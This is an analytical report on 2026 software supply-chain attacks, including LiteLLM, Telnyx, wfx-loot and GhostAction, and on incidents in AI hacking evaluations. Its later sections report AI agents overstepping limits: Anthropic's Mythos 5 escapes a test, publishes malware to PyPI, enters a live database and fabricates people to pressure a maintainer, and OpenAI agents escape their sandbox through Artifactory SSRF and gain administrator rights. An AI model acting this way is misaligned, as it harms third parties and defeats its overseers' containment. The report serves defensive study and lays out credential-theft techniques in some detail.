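Malicious versions of the Telnyx library appeared on PyPI at 03:51 UTC on March 27. According to GitLab's *Telnyx has malicious code in PyPI versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2* (2026), the attackers used compromised PyPI credentials and skipped the project's release pipeline, as with LiteLLM.

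Where they got those credentials is less clear. BeyondMachines reports that Endor Labs thinks the token was most likely in the data stolen through LiteLLM. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to the Trivy exposure, but does not say whether Telnyx had run Trivy itself. Telnyx (2026) was still investigating when it published its notice. The public evidence does not establish whether the attack reached Telnyx through LiteLLM or directly from Trivy.

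Attacks attributed to TeamPCP continued in April with xinference (a Python package for running AI models), the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden, and the SAP packages that carried Mini Shai-Hulud. The Bitwarden tool was a natural next target because people use it in scripts to fetch passwords. These three attacks are less firmly linked to the chain. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) lists Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM and Telnyx as targets of the group's alleged attacks, but does not include the three from April.

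### Exposure times

| Malicious release | Public from (UTC) | How long | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 | about 3 hours | not known |
| Trivy scanning Action | March 19, about 17:43 | about 12 hours | not known |
| Trivy setup Action | March 19, about 17:43 | about 4 hours | not known |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | March 22, 15:43 | about 10 hours | not known |
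| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, 10:39 | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or 40 min (LiteLLM) | over 119,000 downloads |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | March 27, 03:51 | 3 h 42 min (PyPI) or up to 6 h 22 min (Telnyx) | not known |
| Bitwarden command-line tool | April | about 90 minutes | 334 machines reported |

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes for how long the bad LiteLLM versions were public is more credible than 40 minutes. LiteLLM averages about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions. The bad versions' 119,000 downloads work out to about 780 a minute over PyPI's period, but nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, which is far more than the package normally gets in total. PyPI concludes from the lower rate that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

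The two figures for Telnyx may differ only because of wording, since the company says only that PyPI had blocked both versions "by" 10:13. The longer window is safer for checking logs.

An accident sped up the discovery of the LiteLLM malware. The malware caused havoc on the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who then raised the alarm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and its staff blocked the releases 1 hour and 12 minutes later. With Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but it still came nearly two hours after the first report. PyPI now advises users to set a cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases by, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept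 out every PyPI release in the table, as long as nobody bypassed it.

### Victims and suspects

Xakep names Cisco, the European Commission and the AI startup Mercor among the victims, and cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant of more than 1,000 compromised cloud software environments. The Australian Federal Police estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 credentials.

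Later figures for LiteLLM alone were larger. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud division, Samsung and Salesforce. A linked domain doesn't mean the attackers broke into that company, because a single contractor's laptop can hold logins for a dozen clients, and an Amazon address appears wherever someone uses Amazon's cloud. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected pipelines, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the figure needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

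The malware bore the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua finds the attribution plausible because the code and methods overlap with the group's earlier work, but notes that the name could be a false trail. On August 26, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with computer offences as alleged members of the group. Krebs connects TeamPCP with the Shai-Hulud worm in general, but Charlie Eriksen of Aikido disagrees about the 2025 outbreak. He says the group copied the worm later and nobody knows who wrote the original. Eriksen does not consider TeamPCP especially sophisticated, and thinks it was dangerous because it quickly turned other people's published exploits and malware into working attacks.

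### LiteLLM again, in October

After March, LiteLLM split its pipeline into isolated parts, switched to trusted publishing and began signing its container images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on October 21.

The cause was again a credential that the team should have revoked. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file into a public repository. It contained the master key to a server running the company's experimental AI agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one. On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the server and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The platform used this token to propose code changes,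 and a token limited to that task would have given the attacker almost no further access.

With the owner's rights, the attacker ran pipeline jobs that stole tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had previously required approval for each release from an account tied to a particular device. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker met this two-person requirement alone, using one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it.

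PyPI blocked the release after about 100 minutes and, by Wiz's count, 49,000 downloads. That is about 490 a minute, or a fifth of LiteLLM's normal rate of 23 million a week, compared with nearly half in March. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources, but it suggests that more users had stopped taking the newest version automatically. Those who had installed it had little time to react. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was already testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud keys could access.

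## The wfx-loot campaign: from stolen GitHub tokens to company clouds

At about 12:45 UTC on November 10, 2026, an attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to change the projects of thousands of developers. By November 12, the attacker's tools had tried the tokens on more than 60,000 repositories and run credential-stealing code in at least 1,800 of them. The security company Aikido described the attack in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. The campaign's name combines the attacker's labels for the malware ("wfx") and the stolen data ("loot").

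TeamPCP had to poison a scanner to get inside other people's build pipelines. The wfx-loot attacker could skip that step because GitHub stores a pipeline's instructions in a workflow file alongside the project's code. Someone who can edit the code can often edit the workflow too, and the pipeline will run whatever they put there. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attacker used valid tokens for real developer and bot accounts and exploited no flaw in GitHub.

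### Testing what each token could change

Each attack began with a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) titled "docs: dependency audit notes", which added a small file of notes. The attacker opened it from a new branch (a parallel version of the code) inside the project itself. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project from their own copy of the code, but creating a branch inside the project requires write access, so each pull request confirmed that the token could change the project.

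Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that Aikido counted 4,837 accounts and 61,764 repositories, about 13 per account. About one in six of the pull requests (10,431) went to repositories that the account did not own but could change as a collaborator or organisation member.

This puts projects with many contributors at particular risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in 50 has a leaked token and that the leaks are independent. If ten people can write to a project, the chance that at least one has a leaked token is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 50 people, it is 64%.

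| Stage of the attack | Count | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that received a test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Test pull requests in repositories the account did not own | 10,431 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received the credential stealer | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Confirmed thefts of credentials | 1,806, later 1,835, then 1,970 | Aikido |

SafeDep's count comes from the Russian technology site iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The count covers only the main branches of public projects, up to 04:36 UTC on November 12. The last of Aikido's three figures comes from Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* and includes only thefts that left public evidence.

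The counts suggest that about one in eight tested repositories received the stealer, which is known to have run in about a quarter of those. Both figures are probably underestimates. Cybernews also reports that a GitHub search for one of the attacker's commit messages returned more than 28,000 changes. Some of these may be repeated changes to the same repositories, and others may have come after SafeDep stopped counting.

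### From write access to the pipeline's secrets

Where the token and the project's settings allowed it, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines. The script went into an existing workflow in 7,309 of SafeDep's repositories, a new workflow in 16, and an npm install script in 771. In those 771, it could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's packages.

StepSecurity found a fourth hiding place in scripts that the pipeline already ran. The attacker may have used this method because GitHub can let a token edit a project's code but not its workflow files. Such a token can still be used to reach the pipeline's secrets if the pipeline runs code that the token can edit.

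Some projects require automated tests to pass before anyone can change the main branch. The script could forge passing results, so this rule gave little protection against an attacker who already had write access. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have been a stronger obstacle, unless the attacker also held that person's token.

The script copied the pipeline's stored secrets, searched the machine's memory, and collected cloud credentials, login keys and command histories. It also took keys for AI services, including Hugging Face, which AI agents had broken into in July with the help of leaked tokens. It then copied the project's source code, its last 100 changes and files that recent pipeline runs had produced.

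The attacker usually undid the change within a minute and deleted the pipeline run's record and logs. iXBT's second report, *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), describes one project where the changes lasted about 50 seconds. By then the pipeline had already started with the malicious version, so undoing the changes did not stop the theft. An owner who checked later would have found clean code, and often the only trace was a gap in the run numbers, because GitHub doesn't reuse the number of a deleted run.

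Blocking the attacker's servers worked only until the script switched to the messaging service Telegram. At first, the script sent the stolen data to fixed internet addresses, which security companies published. At 01:10 UTC on November 12, StepSecurity saw a version that could fall back on Telegram. From about 05:30, new versions used only Telegram, as did every copy StepSecurity sampled between 07:00 and 07:40. Restricting a pipeline's connections to an approved list of servers would have blocked both routes, provided that Telegram was not on the list.

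### From the pipeline to the cloud account

Many pipelines deploy software to a company's cloud servers, so they need a way to log in. Some store a cloud key, while others use short-lived logins. For a short-lived login, GitHub gives the running job a signed statement of which repository it belongs to, and the cloud provider exchanges the statement for a temporary session. Trusted publishing relies on the same kind of signed statement.

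Short-lived logins leave no lasting key to steal, but the wfx-loot script ran inside the job, so it could request the signed statement itself, as the malware at TanStack did. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* describes how the script exchanged these statements for sessions on Amazon's cloud (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. On AWS, it could then take on other roles it found named in the repository. On pipeline machines that a company runs itself, it could also take credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine.

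Because temporary sessions expire, often within an hour or so, the script tried to use them to set up lasting access. On AWS it created permanent access keys and changed the rules about who may use a role. On Azure it registered the compromised repository as a trusted source of logins. These changes required the right to manage other accounts and roles. A pipeline that only uploads files to one storage area doesn't need that right, and a session stolen from a pipeline without it could not have made these changes.

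### Why changing every password was not enough

Rotation, the usual response to a theft of credentials, fails here because the attacker may no longer need the stolen copies.

| What the attacker may have left | Effect of replacing all known secrets | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the pipeline's secrets | The copies stop working | Rotation |
| A new AWS access key | None, if the key is not on the team's list | Finding and deleting the key |
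| An AWS role that accepts any AWS account | None | Restoring the role's trust policy |
| An Azure entry that trusts the repository's pipeline | None | Deleting the entry |

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time, and its trust policy lists who may do so. The script rewrote that policy to accept any AWS account. The attacker can then open their own AWS account and take on the role from there, without any of the victim's credentials.

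The Azure entry instead makes Azure accept a login from the repository's pipeline as if it came from one of the company's own applications. The entry contains no password, so changing the application's password doesn't disable it. The attacker would still have to run something in that repository's pipeline, so the entry is most dangerous if the team has missed a stolen GitHub token or if another contributor leaks one later.

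If a company replaces every password and key but overlooks a changed AWS role, the attacker can still take on that role. If the role can read the company's secret store, the attacker gets the new passwords, and the company has to start again. The same can happen through GitHub if the attacker still has a token that can write to the repository, much as Aqua suspected after the first Trivy break-in.

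It therefore makes sense to revoke the GitHub tokens first, then remove the new keys and changed rules from every cloud account the pipeline could reach, and only then issue new secrets. The cloud provider's logs help with the second step, because deleting a pipeline run on GitHub doesn't delete the cloud's record of the login.

### What limited the harm

The attacker had write access to more than 60,000 repositories but did not put the stealer in most of them. According to StepSecurity, the attacker added it only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup let it run. Many of the others were probably personal projects with no pipeline, so they had no secrets to steal.

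The campaign produced few poisoned packages, although at least 50 of the compromised accounts appear to publish on npm, PyPI or other registries. Aikido thinks the attacker wanted pipeline secrets. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the infected packages may have been a side effect, because some projects publish a new version automatically when their code changes. One was a PHP package, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised. In the affected versions of a Go module, the malware was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds the module.

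The attack could easily have gone further. In May 2026, a campaign called Megalodon made 5,718 malicious changes to 5,561 repositories in six hours, according to Хакер's *Атака Megalodon затронула более 5500 репозиториев на GitHub* (2026). One victim was Tiledesk, which makes open-source chat software. The attackers never got into its npm account, but a maintainer published seven infected versions of the package without knowing the code had changed.

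Since July 28, GitHub has also held suspicious pipeline runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that this stopped every public run Wiz examined in Gheist, a similar campaign that Wiz had followed since September 15. It is unclear why it did not stop wfx-loot in nearly 2,000 cases. Gheist added a new workflow on a new branch, while wfx-loot mostly changed existing workflows on the main branch, which GitHub may have been less likely to flag. The holds may also partly explain why three quarters of the poisoned repositories have no confirmed theft.

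### Private repositories and other unknowns

Researchers found wfx-loot by searching GitHub's public records, which do not include private repositories. The script has settings for private repositories, and Cybernews reports that the campaign affected some, but nobody outside GitHub and the affected companies can count them.

Private repositories probably fared badly, judging by the Gheist campaign. GitHub's hold does not apply to them, and Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz saw the malicious workflows finish there. The workflows printed the secrets into the pipeline's own log in a scrambled form that GitHub's filter did not recognise, and the attacker downloaded the log through GitHub, so companies had no outside server to block. Many companies also keep the code that runs their products in private repositories,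 so the secrets there are often worth more.

The number of cloud accounts that the wfx-loot attacker entered is also unknown. The published counts cover repositories, and the descriptions of cloud access come mainly from reading the script, which shows what it could do with sufficient rights but not how often it succeeded.

Aikido found compromised accounts that could change repositories belonging to Nextcloud, the US General Services Administration and the French government's digital service, but cautions that the malware did not necessarily run there. StepSecurity did find a malicious change in one Nextcloud repository. The attacker also changed 28 repositories of the test-automation project WebdriverIO through the project's bot account, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*.

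StepSecurity could not establish how the attacker got the tokens. It traced 173 test pull requests from 19 accounts to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io. These tokens let the app act for users who connect their GitHub accounts. StepSecurity found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io. The 173 pull requests are less than 0.3% of the total, and most of the rest came from other credentials, such as tokens that developers had created for their own use.

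### GhostAction and the reuse of victims

Some of the accounts had already been victims of GhostAction, a campaign that adds fake security checks to pipelines to steal their secrets. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, found the first wave in September 2025 and counted 3,325 stolen secrets.

The campaign returned on October 8, 2026, when someone used two developers' accounts to add a false "security audit" to every repository the accounts could change, including some that had been inactive for a decade. One of the developers was the original author of a project owned by Uber and still had write access to it. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much higher total than the Socket research it is based on, *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026). Hundreds is more credible, since Poireault also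 writes that the two accounts changed hundreds of repositories.

This version of GhostAction searched each project's entire history as well as its current files. Git keeps earlier versions of code, so anyone who can read the history can still find a password that a developer deleted years ago. Deleting a leaked key from the code does not help unless the developer also revokes it.

According to Aikido, accounts that GhostAction hit in October were about 1,000 times more likely than others to turn up in wfx-loot. GitHub has well over 100 million accounts, so an average account had less than one chance in 20,000 of being among the 4,837 in wfx-loot. If Aikido used all accounts as its baseline, at most about 5% of GhostAction's victims were hit again. Because the tools and servers differed, Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. In more than 100 repositories, however, the wfx-loot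 attacker put the new malware into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind and the owners had still not removed about a month later.

### How long stolen credentials keep working

Wiz traced Gheist's tokens partly to the Trivy compromise of March 2026 and partly to infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and tokens from people's computers. Gheist was active from at least mid-September, so some tokens stolen through Trivy apparently still worked about six months later. The reports do not break down the 850 or more accounts by source.

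Megalodon fits the same pattern. The security company Hudson Rock found 331 of the 978 GitHub accounts used in that campaign (34%) in data that infostealers had collected earlier. Many of the account owners had therefore been exposed before the attack, though the matches don't prove that the attackers got the tokens from that data. Most of the stolen npm tokens from the November 2025 worm still worked when researchers tested them, which also fits this pattern.

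Owners are slow to react even when the evidence is in their own projects. About 92% of the wfx-loot test pull requests were still open when Aikido counted them, although each one publicly showed that the account was compromised. Some of these projects must be abandoned, so the figure overstates how many active developers ignored a warning. But an abandoned project can still hold a working key, and its owner's token may still give access to other projects.

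Attackers use stolen credentials much faster than owners revoke them. In the Gheist campaign, someone used an affected company's cloud credentials to list its stored secrets hours after the attackers had copied its private code. The wfx-loot script automatically tried to create new cloud access during the same pipeline run in which it stole the credentials. Even a team that revoked everything an hour after the theft, which would have been unusually quick, could have been too late to prevent that.

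A group that Google calls UNC6780 stole credentials through poisoned packages. Google saw the group sell the data or work with gangs that extort companies. It also saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks.

The service that issued a credential can sometimes cancel it before its owner does. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how, after the first GhostAction wave, a PyPI administrator cancelled all the affected PyPI tokens and told the maintainers. The attackers had stolen some of the tokens but published nothing with them. In the wfx-loot campaign, the stolen secrets belonged to dozens of different services, so no single issuer could cancel them all, and each victim had to find and cancel them one by one.

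## Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI: a package name that nobody had registered

On July 18, 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, put malware on PyPI during a test of its hacking ability. Most of the attackers described so far started with a token stolen from somebody whose packages or projects already had users. Mythos 5 instead opened a new account and published a package under a name that nobody had registered, and 15 machines installed it. Anthropic made the incident public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

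### How the test reached the internet

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the testers hide secret text on a machine and ask the model to break in and find it. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, based this one on a fictional company. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and put no limit on where it could look. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither noticed until late July. Mythos 5 got out after about 30 of its 1,881 actions, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. OpenAI's models, by contrast, needed a zero-day to get out of their test.

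Early on, the model reasoned that publishing malware on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) and partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took for a staged date. In July, Anthropic attributed the attack to this mistaken belief, but by September it no longer accepted that explanation. Anthropic had shown separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly called the evidence real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task.

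### From a setup document to three uploads

The model found instructions for new developers in the fictional company's files, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model saw that if it published a package under that name, anyone who followed the instructions would install the model's code. Anthropic does not know whether the test's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible that they did.

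The package was called mlflow-ui, a name that suggests a web interface for MLflow, a popular tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. According to OSV's *Malicious code in mlflow-ui (PyPI)* (2026), it falsely listed the MLflow community as its author. Its malicious code ran during installation and again when a program loaded the package.

Opening a PyPI account took the model much longer than planning the attack. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. The model tried to pay for a number with payment processor credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a disposable email provider whose domain PyPI had not blocked. According to Anthropic's timeline, about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the run, came between the first attempts to get an email address and the first upload.

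The model published three versions of mlflow-ui. One of the 15 machines that installed the package sent back working credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI's removal of mlflow-ui stopped the package from spreading but did not stop the model, which was preparing another malicious package when the run hit its time limit.

### How long the package was online

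Accounts of the duration range from 18 to 90 minutes. Anthropic's July report gave roughly one hour. The later assessment, dated September 9 in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, at first gave about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected the next day to less than an hour. Articles based on the uncorrected version, such as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, still give the longer figure.

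PyPI's public change log points to a much shorter time. The journalist Hakan Tanrıverdi looked the package up there and reported, in a newsletter signed only with a first name, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication (*The recent Anthropic security incident*, Hakan, 2026). The log's creation time converts to 11:27 UTC, and OSV's malware record dates from 11:43, which fits that account. But Tanrıverdi's article for the German broadcaster ZDF, *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic*, counts the 18 minutes from when a researcher reported the package. The log is better evidence of when PyPI acted, and either reading fits Anthropic's corrected figure.

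It is also unclear who deserves credit for the removal. Anthropic writes that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Tanrıverdi credits Kamil Mańkowski, a researcher in Vienna whose automated laboratory examines new Python packages and issues up to 100 warnings a day. Mańkowski read the code, recognised it as malware and reported it. Both accounts can be true, because reports from people PyPI trusts can trigger an automatic quarantine (PyPI, 2026). This happened with the Telnyx releases in March, though that block took about 12 times as long.

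The newsletter reports 19 downloads of the fake package on July 18 with pip, Python's standard installer. That is close to Anthropic's count of 15 systems, since one machine can download more than one version. The real mlflow package had 778,243 downloads the same day. Tanrıverdi imagines one in a hundred of its users installing the fake by mistake, which would have exposed some 7,800 sets of credentials in a day. That seems too high, because the real package averages about 9,700 downloads in 18 minutes, one percent of which is 97, and few people would add "-ui" to the name by accident.

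### Why the main victim was a malware scanner

Nobody outside the exercise had a reason to install mlflow-ui, because the only instructions that mentioned it belonged to a fictional company. But security companies automatically install new packages from public registries to check them for malware, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems were such scanners. The systems fetched the package themselves as part of their normal operation, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model neither reached them nor knew about them.

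A scanner can read a package's code without running it, but malware authors disguise their code, so many scanners also install the package and watch what it does. This is safe as long as any malware that runs finds nothing it can use. Fourteen of the 15 scanners apparently exposed nothing useful, but the fifteenth held credentials that worked elsewhere. Anthropic believes the company had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

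Someone else would probably have obtained that scanner's credentials before long. Sonatype counted nearly 50 secret-stealing packages published per day in 2025, and a scanner that covers all the big registries will run many of them.

It was unclear at first whether the model had broken into a real system or a decoy, which security companies sometimes set up to study attackers. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic had not said which it was. The September assessment calls the database live, which makes a decoy less likely. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

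### Keeping secrets off analysis machines

StepSecurity also runs malicious packages as part of its business, and says Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the victim. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) lists the company's rules for running these packages. Each package runs on a fresh virtual machine that the company destroys afterwards. The machine holds no production secrets, customer data or tokens for StepSecurity's own systems. A monitor, which StepSecurity also sells, records every program, file and outgoing connection.

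Keeping secrets off the machine would have been the most important protection here. Destroying a machine after the analysis stops malware from persisting, but malware can copy a password in seconds, before the machine is destroyed. noze also concludes that an environment built to run hostile code must hold no secrets that are useful elsewhere.

Keeping credentials off the analysis machine is hard because a scanner has to deliver its results somewhere. The easy way is to give the machine a password for the results database. That is one plausible reason this scanner held database credentials, though Anthropic has not explained why it did. A safer design gives the analysis machine no login and has a separate system collect the results from outside. That system also has to treat the results as untrusted, since the malware may have written them.

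A cloud machine with no stored passwords can still have access to the company's cloud account, because the provider may issue credentials to the machine itself. The wfx-loot script exploited this. The analysis machines should therefore run in a separate account with no rights to anything else.

Whether to allow outgoing traffic is a harder choice. If the company blocks all of it, stolen data can't leave, but malware that can't reach its server may do nothing, and the scan then reveals little. If the company allows it, anything on the machine can leak. Recording the traffic shows the company what left and where it went, but doesn't prevent theft. If the machine holds no real secrets, letting the malware connect is an acceptable risk. The company can also plant fake credentials that trigger an alarm when someone tries them, which would have warned this victim.

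### Dependency confusion, typosquatting and unclaimed names

There are several ways to profit from a package name without breaking into the account of the person who owns it.

In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number, so that installers choose the public one. The attacker first has to learn the name, perhaps from a file that a developer made public. OSV's *Malicious code in anthropickit (PyPI)* (2026) describes a package from June 2026 with the version number 999.9.9, which no ordinary project would reach. The company can prevent the attack by setting its artifact repository never to look for internal package names in public registries.

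Typosquatters register a name that resembles a popular one and rely on people misspelling or misreading it. OSV's *Malicious code in anthropy (PyPI)* describes an example aimed at users of "anthropic", the package Python programs use to connect to Anthropic's models.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the setup instructions named a package that didn't exist anywhere, so there was no private package for a public one to override. The newsletter calls it typosquatting because the name resembles MLflow's, but a victim who typed the instructions exactly as written would have installed the malware. The same thing can happen when a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist and an attacker has registered the name first, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

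### Names that language models invent

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the best-known measurement of these invented names. The study had 16 language models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package they named against lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. The commercial models invented 5.2% of their packages on average, and the openly available ones 21.7%.

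An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if the model repeats it, because the attacker has to register the name before the victim tries to install it. The team therefore took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came up all ten times, and for 39% it never came up again. An attacker could ask a model common programming questions, note the invented names that recur, and register them.

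Those rates are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Sonatype has since measured a different mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that Sonatype examined nearly 37,000 upgrades that developers had made with the help of language models and classed 28% of the recommendations as hallucinations, mostly versions that didn't exist. An invented version of a real package is much less dangerous than an invented package, because an outsider can't publish it and the installation normally fails. The 28% therefore doesn't show whether models now invent package names more or less often.

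Coding agents can now look up a package before installing it, which catches an invented name as long as nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup succeeds and the package seems real, so the agent also has to check things like the package's age and whether the project it is supposedly part of links to it.

### Which defences would have helped

A reserved namespace is a group of names in which only one owner can publish. On npm, a company can own a prefix such as "@company/", and Maven Central makes publishers prove that they control the matching internet domain. Reserved namespaces are a strong defence against dependency confusion if a company keeps all its internal packages under its own prefix, but they do much less against misspelt and invented names, which can fall outside every reserved group. If the MLflow project could have reserved every name beginning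 with "mlflow-", PyPI would have refused the model's upload, but it would also have refused harmless add-ons by other people. Anyone who publishes setup instructions can at least register the package names in them.

Obstacles at sign-up slowed Mythos 5 down a great deal but didn't stop it, because it needed only one unblocked email provider. A person might have given up when asked for a phone number, but an agent can keep trying until its time runs out. Such obstacles do make each account take more effort to create, which matters most to attackers who need many accounts. This helps only if the registry also limits how many packages a new account can publish.

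Mythos 5 also had no maintainer to persuade on PyPI, because publishing a new package needs nobody's approval, whereas changing an existing one does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in July. Kumari reports that the model sent malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. According to noze, the maintainer refused.

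Later models still took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, but less often. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic ran these models without the safeguards included in its released products, and an attacker might use a model that has none.

Automatic quarantine worked well and protected anyone who would have installed the package after the first 18 minutes. It can't protect the first installers, which here were the scanners. This is partly unavoidable, because somebody has to examine a new package before anyone can report it. Quarantine also depends on people like Mańkowski, who told Tanrıverdi that no AI does the analysis in the Vienna laboratory. PyPI now publishes each project's quarantine status in a standard machine-readable form, which a company's artifact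 repository could use to stop serving stored copies of quarantined packages.

A list of permitted packages is the strongest of these defences for an ordinary company. Its machines can install only approved packages, so a request for a misspelt or invented name fails even if an attacker has registered it. However, somebody has to review every new dependency, including the indirect ones, and the list doesn't help if the reviewer approves any plausible name, such as mlflow-ui. Many companies will therefore prefer a cooldown, which would have blocked mlflow-ui without anyone having to judge it. A malware scanner can use neither defence, because its job is to install new and unknown packages, so it has to run on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

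## Artifactory at OpenAI: an internal package mirror becomes a way out

OpenAI deliberately cut its test machines off from the internet, unlike the machines in Anthropic's test, which had access because two companies had misunderstood each other. Its AI agents still got out several times between May and July 2026, through a JFrog Artifactory server that OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

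OpenAI described the events in a 37-page technical report on August 26, and outsiders have checked only part of it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, who looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI chose those dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the spring and of July 19 therefore relies on OpenAI's own investigation, though OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings.

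### Why the agents had a package server

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers, isolated environments where a program sees only its own files and tools. Agents that write software need packages, so OpenAI let the containers connect to an internal Artifactory server that could fetch packages from the internet. The server kept the containers from contacting public registries directly, and OpenAI also expected it to make installations more reliable. Some runs could also load web pages through a separate cache with central rules.

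This arrangement is weak because a firewall decides only which machine may connect to which. The containers had to reach Artifactory, and Artifactory had to reach the internet. The firewall can't distinguish a connection Artifactory makes to fetch a package from one a container has tricked it into making. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) points out that a package proxy in this position becomes the network's entire perimeter.

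On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting Artifactory, which those controls had to let through.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The request has the server's network access, not the attacker's.

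Artifactory normally fetches the package a user requests from a registry the administrator has chosen. An SSRF flaw lets the user choose the address too. Artifactory fetches whatever is there and returns the response, so the user can browse the internet through it. At the firewall, this traffic looks like the server's routine package downloads.

On June 12, agents used the same trick to make Artifactory send a request to its own internal interface, which returned the software's version number. This was harmless in itself, but many internal services answer any request that comes from the right machine.

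SSRF flaws are hard to eliminate from a package mirror because its purpose is to fetch things for other people. JFrog published six advisories for SSRF flaws in Artifactory between July 27 and August 25. Five of them concern different kinds of source, such as Terraform, Ansible and Cargo repositories, and each kind has its own rules for building an address. Administrators can probably put some of these flaws out of reach by switching off unused formats.

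### From a stray file to administrator rights

| Date (2026, UTC) | What the agents did | Weakness | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote the first stray file | Permission to write | None recorded |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | SSRF | A team noticed |
| June 26 | Became administrators | Faulty signature check | Alert on June 27, test continued |
| July 4 | Overloaded the server | None needed | Server taken offline on July 5 |
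| July 8 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | SSRF | None recorded |
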